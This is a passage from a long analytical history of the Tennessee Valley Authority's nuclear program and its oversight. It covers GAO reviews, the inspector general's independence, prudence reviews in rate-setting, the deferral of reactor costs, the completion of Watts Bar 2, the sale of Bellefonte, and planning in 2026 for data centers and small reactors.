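TVA was fairly willing to accept advice on forecasting, buying and bookkeeping, and the coal savings alone show that advisory checks can be worthwhile. GAO had much less success when it asked Congress to limit TVA's freedom.

GAO's legal opinions had more effect when Congress was ready to act. In the early 1980s, TVA's board planned retention bonuses that would have raised senior officials' pay above the federal cap. GAO questioned whether the plan was legal, Congress moved to stop it, and the board backed down. TVA did not back down when GAO objected to White's contract in 1986.

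### An inspector general chosen by the board

TVA also had its own internal auditors. GAO's *TVA's Internal Audit Improved but Inspector General May Still Be Needed* (1982) advised Congress to watch their progress for several months before deciding whether TVA needed an inspector general. In 1983, GAO noted that the auditors lacked an inspector general's independence and reporting duties. TVA considered its arrangement appropriate.

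The board changed course and created an Office of the Inspector General (OIG) eight weeks after Sequoyah shut down. The OIG gives its founding date as 18 October 1985. The first inspector general, Norman Zigrossi, had run the FBI's Washington field office, the Los Angeles Times reported in *TVA Appoints FBI Agent as First Inspector General*. The board modelled the office on those in federal departments, but it appointed the inspector general itself, whereas the President appointed those in the departments.

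Auditors may soften their findings about people who can end their careers, cut their budgets or withhold records. An inspector general appointed by TVA's board could check the managers for the board. But the board itself had made the most expensive decisions, and the inspector general depended on it for his job.

GAO's *Inspectors General* (1989) examined how the arrangement worked. Zigrossi's term as inspector general was at least three years. The board had to give Congress its reasons if it removed him early, but it was unclear whether it had to explain a decision not to reappoint him. His first term ended in January 1989, and he stayed on without a new term. GAO recommended that the board also report its reasons for not reappointing an inspector general.

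GAO found no interference in Zigrossi's work, however. The board had given him the resources he requested, and he had 174 employees by July 1988. In October 1986 he criticised the board and senior managers over how they had hired a nuclear adviser, presumably White. The next month he recommended suspending TVA's top operating official for 10 to 20 days for a breach of ethics. GAO therefore saw no need for the President to appoint the inspector general.

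At first the inspector general's office did little to examine whether TVA was making good investments. It issued 43 audit reports in the year to March 1988. Of these, 38 dealt with financial controls, contracts or the accounts of organisations that TVA helped to fund, and only four examined efficiency or results. Its investigators looked into fraud, internal matters and nuclear complaints. Zigrossi gave up much of the routine financial work in May 1988, partly to free his staff for audits they chose themselves. GAO objected because the work went to the chief financial officer, who had a conflict of interest in assessing TVA's financial controls.

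TVA's retirement system refused to let Zigrossi audit it. He could have subpoenaed its records and let a court settle the dispute, but he did not. In October 1988 Congress wrote the inspector general's office into law, along with those at 32 other federal bodies, and left the board to appoint the inspector general. That autumn, TVA OIG (1988) welcomed the permanent subpoena power but did not expect the law to change the office's work radically.

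### When the chairman and the inspector general fell out

GAO based its favourable view of the arrangement on three years in which the board had left Zigrossi alone. The office's relations with the board later grew much worse under Craven Crowell, who became chairman in 1993.

In 1994 TVA gave $30 million to a new Center for Rural Studies. The draft agreement had included safeguards to keep the center accountable to TVA. According to GAO, TVA's chairman, Crowell, ordered them removed and made himself head of the center's management committee for an unlimited term. GAO (2000) credits the inspector general's investigation with ending the agreement in 1995, and TVA got its money back.

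By 1999 the inspector general, George Prosser, was in a dispute with Crowell, the chairman of the board that could remove him. Prosser accused Crowell of trying to interfere with the office's independence, and Crowell accused Prosser of misusing its credit card. GAO traced Prosser's complaint to a disagreement over whether Crowell could order a broad review of the office and hire an outside organisation to do it. Crowell sent his allegations to a federal integrity committee. TVA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (1999) came out under an interim head while Prosser was on leave pending an FBI investigation. Prosser had returned by the following April, when he signed TVA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2000).

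Later in 2000 Congress gave the President the power to appoint the inspector general, with Senate confirmation. TVA's board could no longer choose or dismiss the inspector general, but the office now depended on the President and the Senate to fill vacancies. According to the TVA OIG, Jill Matthews began leading the office as acting inspector general in September 2017 and later led it as deputy. She was still filling in about three years after she started.

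### The case for leaving the board alone

Defenders of autonomy argue that the public knows whom to blame when one board makes all the decisions. If a commission sets the rates, a council chooses the plants and Congress approves the budget, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. Congress accepted much of this argument in 1933, when it wanted a "legislative framework" for TVA rather than a "legislative straightjacket". GAO partly agreed, warning that federal rate approval or a regional council would make the board less directly accountable.

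Bonneville's experience gives the argument some support. Federal regulators had fallen two to three years behind in approving its rates, which made its finances harder to plan. Nuclear construction was also driving up rates in its region, despite the additional reviews. Congress had created the planning council only after the reactors were under way, so this was not a full test of the council.

Independence may also have helped TVA cancel reactors, because its board could stop eight of them without needing the votes of members of Congress whose districts would lose construction jobs.

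But someone must be able to hold the board responsible. None of the three directors who testified in December 1980 had been on the board that ordered the reactors, and Freeman could fairly attribute the program to earlier boards. No President dismissed a director over the program. GAO also found that the board rarely explained its choices clearly, which made them hard to judge. Consumer groups said the board had often made up its mind before it asked for comments. Publishing its reasons would have made the board easier to hold responsible without giving another body authority over it.

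Critics can also overstate the effects of weak oversight. Glozer (2014), in *Time for the Sun to Set on the Tennessee Valley Authority*, blames it for costly decisions and high rates, but more closely supervised utilities had similar troubles.

The argument for autonomy is stronger for buying coal than for ordering reactors. Directors who sign bad coal contracts will probably still be in office when TVA has to pay for them. By 1982 TVA's directors had served a little over eight years on average, but Watts Bar 1 took 23 years to build, and everyone who had voted to order it had left the board before it produced any power.

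## Setting prices and deciding who pays for failed reactors

When a utility abandons a reactor or spends far too much on one, it still has to repay what it borrowed. For a private utility, a state commission decides how to split the loss between customers and shareholders. TVA has no shareholders, and its own board decided when customers would start paying.

### How a state commission decides

A private utility that wants higher prices applies to its state commission and lists its costs. The commission's staff examine these costs, and consumer advocates, large customers and local governments can dispute them at hearings. The utility normally recovers the cost of a power plant over many years, and meanwhile earns a return on its rate base, the investment it has not yet recovered.

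Commissions use two tests to decide which costs customers should bear. In a prudence review, they ask whether managers made reasonable decisions given what they knew at the time. High costs do not prove imprudence, so the commission must identify poor decisions and estimate how much they added to the cost. Many states also ask whether a plant is "used and useful", meaning that it serves customers. A well-managed project can still fail this test if demand disappears before the reactor is finished. Shareholders bear any cost that the commission disallows.

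Commissions seldom needed the prudence test before utilities ran into trouble with their nuclear plants. By one count, they made significant use of it in nine cases in the thirty years before 1974 and in 42 cases in the next ten. A lawyer for California's commission told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that Pacific Gas & Electric would probably recover only about $3.5 billion of the $5.5 billion it had spent on the Diablo Canyon plant. Also in the 1980s, New York's commission disallowed almost $1.4 billion of spending on the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Shareholders stood to lose about $3.4 billion on the two plants.

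### Shoreham: badly managed

In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company planned a 540-megawatt reactor at Shoreham that would cost $124 million and start running in 1973. By the end of 1987 the plant had cost more than $5 billion and still had not entered commercial service. New York's commission opened a prudence investigation in 1979 and ruled in December 1985, after hearings that produced more than 11,600 pages of testimony. Four commissioners voted to disallow $1.395 billion of the cost, while the other three wanted to disallow at least $1.875 billion.

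Long Island Lighting challenged the decision in court. Justice Yesawich (1987), in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y*, described the decisions behind the figure. In 1968 the company's vice-president of engineering recommended deferring the project, but the board approved a larger, 820-megawatt reactor. The company did not enlarge the structure around it, so workers got in each other's way. In 1971 it stopped engineering work when the designs were 55 percent complete, although it had planned to reach 80 percent without a break. When work resumed, the drawings could not keep ahead of construction. A 1977 survey found that workers spent 21 percent of their time on direct work, compared with an industry average of 31.5 percent.

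The lighting company had hired Stone & Webster as the engineering contractor on the recommendation of an executive whose son-in-law was credited with winning the contract for the firm. Stone & Webster later supplied Steven White to TVA.

The commission also criticised the company for understaffing quality assurance and cooperating poorly with the NRC. Auditors and regulators found similar faults at TVA, but none of them could make TVA absorb any of the resulting costs. Even at Shoreham, the disallowance covered little more than a quarter of the cost, and the company could still seek the other $3.6 billion or more from its customers.

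### Duquesne: reasonable but useless

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) concerned spending on cancelled reactors. In 1967 two Pennsylvania companies, Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power, joined three other utilities in a plan to build seven large reactors. The group cancelled four of them in 1980, by which time Duquesne had spent $34.7 million on its share and Pennsylvania Power $9.6 million. The state commission found that the two companies' decisions had been reasonable at every stage and allowed them to recover the money over ten years, about $3.5 million a year for Duquesne.

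Pennsylvania had meanwhile passed a law barring utilities from charging for a plant until it was "used and useful in service to the public". The commission interpreted the law as letting the companies recover the original cost of the cancelled reactors but not earn a return on it. The state's supreme court ruled that the law barred both. The companies argued that Pennsylvania was taking their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

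Eight justices sided with the state, holding that the Constitution allowed states to let utilities recover every prudent investment but did not require it. The test was whether a company's prices as a whole gave its owners a reasonable return for their risk. The disputed $3.5 million was less than half a percent of Duquesne's yearly revenue, and neither company had shown that its overall return was too low. States could therefore make shareholders pay for a prudent investment that failed, as long as the total loss did not become confiscatory.

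Supporters of the used-and-useful test say it treats utilities like other businesses, which lose money on products that nobody buys. Utilities reply that it punishes managers for events they could not foresee and will lead investors to demand higher returns, which customers will pay for. Pennsylvania softened the rule in 1985 by letting its commission allow utilities to recover prudent spending on cancelled reactors from customers.

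Some people also suspected that commissions were taking advantage of companies that could not move their power plants. Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, tested this by studying how all the utilities under a given commission invested, including those that had lost nothing. If a commission had acted opportunistically, the other companies it regulated would also have had reason to invest less. They found little evidence of opportunism.

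### How TVA's board set prices

Each year TVA estimated the revenue it would need, and its board set prices to raise that amount. Customers paid for a working plant through depreciation, which spreads its cost over its expected life. They did not start repaying the cost of an unfinished reactor until TVA completed or cancelled it.

In September 1994 TVA had almost $14 billion invested in five reactors that produced no power: both units at Watts Bar, both at Bellefonte, and Browns Ferry 3. GAO estimated that customers were already paying $833 million a year in interest on that money, about 15 percent of TVA's power revenue, but had not begun to pay back the $14 billion. More than $5 billion of it was interest that TVA had added to the reactors' cost during construction instead of charging customers at the time.

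Leaving these costs out helped the board keep prices unchanged from 1988, as did real savings. TVA cut its workforce from about 34,000 to 16,500 and refinanced about $20 billion of debt, which lowered its average interest rate from 10.1 to 7.3 percent. It estimated the total savings at more than $800 million a year. The price freeze was popular with industrial customers, who had faced increases of 38 percent in 1975 and 46 percent in 1976.

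Customers could have put pressure on the board by leaving. Memphis, which bought over 10 percent of TVA's power, looked into leaving in the late 1980s. The city's forecasts of TVA's wholesale price in 2010 ranged from 4.0 to 8.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1988 dollars, depending largely on what happened to the reactors. Memphis stayed after TVA offered concessions. In 1989 TVA began requiring distributors to give ten years' notice before leaving, up from four. Four County, a Mississippi cooperative, gave notice in 1993 and later received 22 proposals from other suppliers. It expected to save about 25 percent but could not leave until 2003 without risking legal action.

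### The cost still to come

GAO calculated how much more revenue TVA would need each year once it began charging for the five reactors. It divided each cost by the number of years over which TVA might recover it.

| Reactors | Cost to recover | Years | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar 2, Bellefonte 1 and 2 | $6.2 billion | 30 | $207 million |
| Watts Bar 1 | $6.8 billion | 40 | $170 million |
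| Browns Ferry 3 | $1.7 billion | 22 | $77 million |
| Total | $14.7 billion | | $454 million |

The total is higher than $14 billion because it includes about $900 million that TVA still had to spend on Watts Bar 1 and Browns Ferry 3. TVA needed $5.3 billion of revenue in 1994, so another $454 million would raise that by about 9 percent. If TVA recovered the $6.2 billion over 15 years instead of 30, the yearly total would be $660 million, or 12 percent. Neither figure includes the cost of running the reactors.

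TVA was poorly placed to absorb such an increase. It spent 35 percent of its revenue on financing costs in 1994, while nine neighbouring private utilities averaged 16 percent and none exceeded 20 percent. The private figures include dividends, which a company can cut in a bad year. Without dividends on ordinary shares, the private utilities averaged 8 percent.

American Electric Power, a private company to the north, made a useful comparison because it was about the same size as TVA.

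| Fiscal year 1994 | TVA | American Electric Power |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (megawatts) | 25,913 | 23,670 |
| Electricity sold (billion kilowatt-hours) | 122.6 | 116.7 |
| Revenue | $5.4 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Total assets | $31.8 billion | $15.7 billion |
| Assets not yet charged to customers | $15.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Debt | $26.1 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Financing costs, including dividends | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |

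TVA had twice the assets and four times the debt of American Electric, but sold only slightly more electricity. American Electric had also cancelled reactors, but it wrote off the cost quickly. TVA spent less on fuel and paid no federal income tax, but in GAO's view these advantages did not make up for its higher financing costs.

### TVA's reply

TVA strongly disagreed. It said it was financially healthy, could service its debt and was ready to compete. It also objected to several parts of the analysis.

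The 35 and 16 percent figures count what each utility paid to lenders and shareholders together. They therefore already allow for TVA's objection that it was unfair to compare it with companies that could sell shares, since it could raise outside money only by borrowing. The objection is a good one against comparing debts alone.

TVA also objected that GAO had combined reactors TVA was about to finish with reactors on which work had stopped. Watts Bar 1 and Browns Ferry 3, which were due to start running within a year, accounted for about half of TVA's uncharged assets. Even without them, TVA would have had about 30 times as much in uncharged assets as American Electric.

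TVA said accounting rules did not allow it to start charging for the other three reactors, but GAO said the rules required it to start at once because these were no longer real construction projects. TVA had done little work on them for nearly seven years and had announced that it would not finish them by itself. Its outside auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, approved the 1994 accounts but drew attention to the $6.2 billion.

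TVA expected Watts Bar 1 and Browns Ferry 3 to bring in $626 million a year, enough to avoid a price increase. To earn that much, TVA would have needed demand to rise by more than 10 percent in the year the reactors opened. It forecast demand growth of 2.4 percent a year, which would have brought in about $130 million. The rest of the reactors' output would have replaced power from TVA's other plants or gone to other buyers at lower prices.

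TVA also moved almost $1.5 billion of cost from Watts Bar 1 to Watts Bar 2 in its calculation. Customers would start paying for the first reactor as soon as it entered service, while TVA had put off a decision about the second until at least 2000. The change lowered the expected yearly charge for Watts Bar 1 by $43 million but saved no money. A private utility would have had to justify such a change to its commission.

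TVA cited a study that found TVA produced power cheaply. It had commissioned the study from Palmer Bellevue, a division of its own auditor, Coopers & Lybrand. The study left out interest and depreciation, which accounted for more than half of the revenue TVA needed.

### After the price freeze

In July 1997 TVA published a ten-year plan that accepted much of the criticism. TVA would raise prices in 1998, bringing in about $325 million a year, and use the money to help halve its debt. GAO reported in 1999 that TVA also intended to recover through prices all but $500 million of the $8.5 billion in costs it had deferred. The $8.5 billion no longer included Watts Bar 1 and Browns Ferry 3, which were running by then. The price increase was about 6 percent of TVA's 1994 revenue, so TVA was under pressure to raise prices, but customers paid less than the extra 9 percent estimated in 1995.

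TVA soon fell behind. In a review published in February 2001, GAO compared the plan with the results.

| | Plan of 1997 | Position or new target by early 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt reduction, 1998 to 2000 | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Debt in September 2007 | $13.2 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Deferred costs left in September 2007 | $0.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

TVA had earned less than expected and spent more on new generating capacity, pollution controls and operations. It had recovered $1.1 billion of deferred costs on schedule but added about $600 million of new ones. It still carried $6.3 billion in costs for Watts Bar 2 and Bellefonte, slightly more than in 1994. Its financing costs had improved but still took 28 cents of each revenue dollar, compared with about 9 cents in fixed financing costs at likely competitors. TVA owed about $25.2 billion in 2008, so it missed even the easier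 target.

TVA nevertheless did not default, largely because its customers could not buy power elsewhere. The 1995 warning about its survival depended on TVA facing competition, but in 2001 TVA was still exempt from having to carry rivals' power to its customers. GAO's *Federal Electricity Activities* (1997) had concluded that the government was unlikely to lose money on TVA while TVA kept this protection, but that a loss was reasonably possible without it.

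### One failed plant under three rules

Suppose a utility has borrowed $6.2 billion for a plant it will never finish and pays 7.4 percent interest, TVA's average rate in 1995. It could defer the cost indefinitely and charge customers only the interest. It could write off the plant over ten years, charging customers $620 million a year plus interest on the remaining balance. Or a commission could disallow half the cost and let the utility recover the other half on the same ten-year terms.

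| | Indefinite deferral | Ten-year write-off | Half disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay in year 1 | $459 million | $1,079 million | $539 million |
| Customers pay in year 10 | $459 million | $666 million | $333 million |
| Customers pay over ten years | $4.6 billion | $8.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Left for customers to pay after ten years | $6.2 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Loss to shareholders | none | none | $3.1 billion, plus the return on it |

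Under deferral, customers pay less than half as much in the first year as they would under a write-off, so it appeals to a board that has promised stable prices. After 19 years, they have paid as much as the write-off would have cost in total, and the utility still owes the full $6.2 billion.

Deferral costs customers no more in economic terms if they discount future payments at the same 7.4 percent a year, but it changes who pays and what they can see. A family that moves to the region in year 15 pays interest on a plant that other people's representatives ordered decades earlier, and because the utility has never declared a loss, the family may not know it.

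Of the three options, only a disallowance reduces the total that customers pay, and it does so by taking $3.1 billion from shareholders.

### Who would pay a penalty at TVA

If a commission had disallowed half of TVA's $6.2 billion, TVA would still have owed its lenders the full amount. The law required its prices to cover debt service, so customers would eventually have paid the $3.1 billion, perhaps under another heading. A used-and-useful rule would have stopped TVA from charging customers for the interest on idle reactors, but TVA had no other large source of money to pay that interest.

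TVA could have recorded the loss against its retained earnings, the profits it had kept from earlier years, but it said in 1995 that its agreements with bondholders prevented this. Recording the loss this way would have made the accounts more realistic but would not have repaid any bonds.

Congress could have made taxpayers pay instead, for example by forgiving the $3.9 billion that TVA owed the government, but most taxpayers had never bought TVA's electricity. Lenders would have lost money only if TVA had defaulted, and they expected the government to prevent that.

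TVA might also have covered a financial penalty by neglecting its other plants. Between 1980 and 1987, while waiting for its reactors, it cut yearly investment in its coal plants from $522 million to $118 million in 1994 dollars. By the mid-1980s, its coal plants and dams were breaking down often and had become expensive to run. A penalty could have led managers to make similar cuts, and customers would later have paid for repairs and replacement power.

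### What a prudence review could still do

A review could have helped TVA's customers even without a financial penalty, because disclosure would have shown the President and Congress whom to hold responsible. The Shoreham hearings put the engineer's ignored warning and the family connection behind the contract on the public record. TVA's industrial customers had to judge the 1979 deferrals without the agency's cost-benefit figures, which a reviewer with the power to demand documents and question managers under oath could have obtained.

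An outside body could also have decided when a deferred reactor counted as abandoned. GAO doubted that a state commission would have let TVA keep billions of dollars in reactor costs out of its prices indefinitely. If the decision had not been the board's, it would have lost its main financial reason to defer a reactor rather than cancel it. Prices would have risen sooner, and customers would have seen what the program had cost while they could still object to the rest of the program.

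Penalizing managers would have avoided charging customers twice. A reviewer could have recommended dismissals or pay cuts, although many of the people responsible for a reactor had usually left before it failed. TVA was slow to tie pay to results. In 1999 it was still developing ways to measure progress on its ten-year plan and did not expect the plan to affect executives' pay until 2001.

A reviewer's most valuable power would have been to block further spending, because nobody has to absorb a loss on money that TVA has not yet spent. In 1990 TVA estimated that Watts Bar 1 needed another $476 million. A reviewer could have approved that sum and required a new decision before TVA spent more. TVA would have reached the limit in 1992, with well over $1 billion of further spending ahead. At the 1994 spending rate of $1.1 million a day, a six-month pause for review with the workforce kept in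 place would have cost about $200 million. To avoid a pause, the reviewer would have had to work while construction continued, or set the spending limits far enough ahead to decide before TVA reached them.

Authority over TVA's prices alone would not have let a federal body control TVA's debt and choice of plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which reviews private utilities' wholesale prices, considers whether a proposed price is reasonable. GAO thought this review might be too limited, and listed a new federal commission with authority over both prices and plants as another option. Such a commission could have refused a reactor before TVA borrowed the money for it. Reviewing prices only afterwards would have left it in the same position as TVA's board, with the same bonds to be repaid by the same customers.

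## Finishing Watts Bar 2, trying to revive Bellefonte and planning new reactors

In 2001 TVA still had $6.3 billion of costs on its books for three unfinished reactors, Watts Bar 2 and the two at Bellefonte. Its board later tried to finish reactors at both plants. TVA completed Watts Bar 2 in October 2016, for almost twice the price the board had first approved, and auctioned Bellefonte the next month. By 2026 it was again planning new reactors, to meet demand from data centers.

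### Pricing a half-built reactor

An owner deciding whether to finish a stalled reactor should consider only the remaining work, but that work is unusually hard to estimate after a long pause.

When TVA stopped work at Bellefonte in 1988, it considered the first reactor 88 percent complete and the second 58 percent. By 2006, according to Bradford, those figures had fallen to 55 and 35 percent. After cancelling the reactors in 2005, TVA had removed and sold steam generators, pumps, condenser tubes and pipework, and moved other parts to its working plants. Engineers who inspected the remaining equipment also judged less of it usable.

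Old records are another problem, because the owner needs drawings and inspection reports that match what workers built. TVA had built much of Watts Bar 2 under the same quality assurance program that delayed Watts Bar 1 by a decade, so it had little reason to trust the second reactor's paperwork.

Safety rules also change while a project is idle. TVA ordered both plants in 1970, before the Browns Ferry fire and the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC tightened its requirements again after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, and TVA had to reassess the earthquake risk at all three of its operating plants.

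### Watts Bar 2

TVA had built about 60 percent of Watts Bar 2 when it stopped construction in 1985. In August 2006 GAO reviewed TVA's latest plan for reducing its debt, which assumed that TVA would add no generating capacity before 2015 except by restarting Browns Ferry 1. Three months later TVA told the NRC that it was studying whether to finish Watts Bar 2, and in August 2007 its board approved the project, a change of plan that no one outside TVA had to approve. The $2.5 billion price was about a fifth of all the capital spending the 2006 plan had allowed over ten years.

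GAO set out the project's history in 2017.

| Date of estimate | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | About $500 million for both Watts Bar reactors | 1977 |
| August 2007 | $2.5 billion to finish the second | August 2012 |
| April 2012 | $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion | December 2015 |
| January 2016 | $4.7 billion | June 2016 |

The reactor entered commercial service in October 2016.

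In April 2012 TVA's inspector general determined that Watts Bar 2 was far behind schedule and "grossly over budget", contrary to information senior managers had released. By then, 56 of the project's planned 60 months had passed. The board approved a higher cost estimate that month.

GAO's chronology does not show how much each cause contributed to the overrun. A smaller project from the same period suggests how TVA's estimates could end up too low. In 2001 TVA began work to get more power from the three Browns Ferry reactors, expecting to finish within two to four years. By 2016 it expected to finish in 2024. The inspector general found that senior managers had told staff to keep the proposal within a certain cost, so staff understated the work required. A contractor then proposed a method that the NRC had not approved. An estimate made this way reflects the cost managers wanted, so it does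 not give the board an independent view.

A low first estimate can also make a project hard to abandon once the money is spent. Suppose TVA had spent the full $2.5 billion by April 2012. Finishing the reactor would then have cost another $1.5 billion to $2 billion, or about $1,300 to $1,700 per kilowatt of capacity, which was low enough to justify continuing. But the whole job came to about $4,000 per kilowatt. The board might have rejected that price in 2007, but nobody presented it with that figure.

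The $4.7 billion excludes what TVA had spent by 1985. In 1994 TVA valued Watts Bar 2 and Bellefonte together at $6.2 billion, and GAO later put spending at Bellefonte at about $5 billion. These figures suggest that TVA had earlier spent more than $1 billion on Watts Bar 2, which would bring the total to roughly $6 billion, without adjusting for inflation. The reactor also opened with a type of steam generator that had leaked early at other plants. Watts Bar 1 had needed new steam generators after nine years, and TVA was already planning to spend about $438 million to replace those at Watts Bar 2.

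TVA had expected to need more power by 2015, but when Watts Bar 2 opened, TVA was forecasting little or no growth in demand. The reactor has since become more useful because demand is rising again, for reasons unrelated to the 2007 decision to finish it.

### Bellefonte after 1988

According to the American Nuclear Society history, TVA restarted construction at Bellefonte in 1993, but GAO reported in 1995 that TVA had done little there for nearly seven years. In 2001 TVA still expected to finish the reactors in 2011 and 2014. It cancelled them in 2005, and the NRC terminated their construction permits in September 2006.

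By then TVA was considering new reactors for the site. In 2007 NuStart, a consortium of utilities and reactor suppliers, applied to build two Westinghouse reactors there under a federal program that paid half the engineering and application costs. When the project fell behind a similar one in Georgia, NuStart moved its main effort and the subsidies to that one.

In 2008 TVA asked the NRC to reinstate the permits for the two old reactors at Bellefonte, and the NRC agreed the following February. This brought the number of reactors planned for the site to four, but TVA soon cut it to one. In August 2011 the board voted to finish the first of the old reactors for $4.9 billion after Watts Bar 2 was done, and TVA dropped the new designs. Two years later it estimated that the job would cost at least $7.5 billion. TVA stopped work and cut the staff at the site from about 540 to 140. Its 2015 long-term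 plan found no need for the reactor, and in 2016 it put Bellefonte up for sale.

Bradford puts spending on Bellefonte over 46 years at $6 billion. The site was appraised at $36 million in 2016. TVA had been paying $10 million to $12 million a year to maintain it, so the appraised value equaled about three years of upkeep. Nuclear Development, a company led by the developer Franklin Haney, won the auction with a bid of $111 million. The only other bidder wanted parts for a reactor in India.

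TVA's customers had already paid for much of the loss. By 2016 the costs TVA had yet to recover for unfinished reactors had fallen to $1.1 billion, although part of the drop since 2001 probably came from completing Watts Bar 2.

Nuclear Development planned to spend another $13 billion finishing both reactors. It had two years to complete the purchase, but in late 2018 TVA withdrew, saying the company had not obtained regulatory approval for the transfer. The company sued. In August 2021 a federal court ruled that TVA did not have to sell but had to pay the company. TVA then let the construction permits expire on 1 October 2021. In late 2026 TVA still owned the site and the two unfinished reactors and had no permit to complete them.

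### What stopped Bellefonte

TVA officials told GAO that they halted work on Bellefonte in 2013 because of weaker demand, concerns about Watts Bar 2 and rising construction costs. GAO also attributed most of the earlier stops and starts to weak demand. But TVA finished Watts Bar 2 despite equally weak demand. The main difference was how much TVA still had to spend. It had already done much of the work at Watts Bar 2, but had yet to spend nearly all of the $7.5 billion for Bellefonte, or about $6,000 per kilowatt.

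The debt limit was probably a secondary obstacle. In 2011 GAO warned that TVA's existing debt might make large investments difficult. By 2016 TVA had about $6 billion of room under the limit, less than the reactor would have cost, so it would have had to pay for part of Bellefonte from revenue or financing that did not count toward the limit. TVA officials did not list the limit among their reasons.

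Federal law requires TVA to compare ways of meeting demand at the lowest cost, which it does in an integrated resource plan. The 2015 plan gave the board grounds to give up on Bellefonte, but work had already stopped two years earlier. Outside opponents had no vote on the reactor, and the NRC had reinstated the reactor's permits. The NRC's authority mattered more to the private buyer, which needed its approval to take over the permits.

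The board's decision to finish Watts Bar 2 first was important because it let TVA see one overrun before committing billions of dollars to a second restart. In the 1970s, TVA had kept starting plants before it knew how the earlier ones would turn out.

### Forecasting demand from data centers

In 2015 TVA expected that it would not need another large around-the-clock power plant for about 20 years. The plan its board approved in August 2026 calls for 11 to 32 gigawatts of new capacity by 2040. The high end exceeds the low end by 21 gigawatts, about as much as all 17 of the original reactors would have supplied.

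A wide range reflects uncertainty better than the single forecast TVA used in 1977, but it lets the board justify almost any building program. DiGangi (2026) reports in *TVA considers up to 26 GW of gas-fired generation* that demand was already growing faster than the main forecast in TVA's earlier draft. Data centers accounted for 18 percent of TVA's industrial load in 2025, and TVA expected their growth to double by 2030, according to Utility Dive. However, Shober notes that TVA's finance chief told the board in November 2026 that power sales for the year had been below budget, but one year is weak evidence either way.

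Data centers pose the same risk as the uranium-enrichment plants did in the 1970s, because a few customers can change their plans and leave TVA with unneeded capacity. In August 2026 the board created a separate rate for data centers to keep other customers from subsidizing them, a change TVA (2026) describes as consumer protection. By November TVA was promoting a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new rules for large customers (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). How well such a deal protects households depends on whether the data center must keep paying if it closes or uses less power than planned.

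Most of the planned capacity would be gas-fired. WPLN News, Nashville's public radio newsroom, reports plans for 7 to 26 gigawatts of gas and up to 5 gigawatts of nuclear power. If demand falls short of forecasts, TVA would lose less on idle gas plants than on idle reactors.

### Small reactors at Clinch River

TVA's own nuclear project is very small by 1970s standards. TVA has a permit to build one 300-megawatt boiling water reactor, the BWRX-300, at Clinch River in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The project manager has described a site with up to four reactors.

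The federal government and a group of companies had earlier planned to build a reactor at Clinch River, a breeder that would make more fuel than it used. Its estimated cost rose from $500 million in 1972 to $4 billion in 1982, but the companies would not contribute more than $250 million, so taxpayers had to cover the overrun. Congress ended the project in 1983, which it could do because the breeder, unlike TVA's own reactors, depended on federal money.

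In 2011 TVA signed a letter of intent for six small reactors at its Clinch River site, but the main company behind the design scaled back its work in 2014 for lack of investors and customers. TVA's 2015 plan found small reactors "cost-prohibitive". TVA kept studying them, and estimated that building some could cost it about $3 billion after partners' contributions. It obtained a permit for the site in 2019 and chose the BWRX-300 reactor design in 2022 (American Nuclear Society's *TVA files for Clinch River SMR construction permit*).

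In May 2025, TVA applied for a permit to build the reactor. That year, Utility Dive reported that the review could last into 2028 on the NRC's usual schedule. But the NRC has since set itself a target of 18 months for such decisions, and it approved the permit on 29 September 2026, after about 16 months (Rowe (2026), in *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*). Sequoyah's permit had taken 22 months. TVA needs a separate license to operate the reactor, which could start up in 2033 at the earliest.

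In November 2026 TVA had "not yet decided" whether to build at Clinch River. TVA's *Third Quarter Fiscal Year 2026 Investor Webcast Transcript* (2026) describes its spending there as "prudently gated", which normally means releasing money in stages. TVA also applied for an $800 million federal grant towards the cost. Staged approval is an improvement on ordering four reactors at once, although TVA's board decides whether the project has passed each stage.

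TVA has also made agreements with private developers. It plans to buy power from a reactor that Kairos Power would build in Oak Ridge, in a deal that includes Google. Another developer, ENTRA1, hopes to build small reactors designed by NuScale. BriefGlance's *TVA Profits Surge, Fueling Massive Nuclear Bet to Power Tech Boom* puts that project at up to 6 gigawatts, more than all the new nuclear capacity TVA's plan allows by 2040.

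If TVA pays only for electricity that these companies deliver, their investors will bear the cost of a failed reactor. Unlike TVA's bondholders, those investors would have a reason to examine the engineering. But TVA's customers could still bear some of the financial risk if the contracts pass on cost overruns or require TVA to pay before a plant runs. According to WPLN News, nobody has yet proved these designs commercially.

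### Fourteen outages in thirteen months

TVA also had trouble with its existing reactors. Using NRC data, WPLN News counted 14 outages across the seven reactors between July 2024 and August 2025, at least 12 of them unplanned. The main generator at Sequoyah 2 failed in July 2024, keeping the reactor out of service for 11 months. The day after it returned, the whole Sequoyah plant went offline. TVA's top nuclear official, Tim Rausch, resigned two weeks later.

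None of the outages directly involved the reactors, so this was very different from 1985. Nuclear power supplied 31 percent of TVA's electricity in the first nine months of the fiscal year, compared with about 40 percent normally. TVA replaced most of the lost power with gas and coal. It first denied that the outages had affected bills, then acknowledged that they had raised its fuel costs, which affect what customers pay. As in the 1980s, customers paid for the replacement power.

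### A board that could not vote

In 2004 Congress passed a law replacing TVA's three full-time directors with nine part-time ones, who hire a chief executive to run it. At least seven of the nine must live in TVA's territory. They serve five-year terms instead of nine-year terms.

Presidents rarely removed directors in TVA's first decades, but Donald Trump has done so repeatedly. In August 2020 he dismissed the chairman, Skip Thompson, and another director, criticising TVA for hiring foreign workers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump fires the Tennessee Valley Authority chair*, 2020). In March 2025 he removed Michelle Moore without giving a reason, which left five directors and four vacancies, according to Fortune (2025). He removed the chairman soon afterwards.

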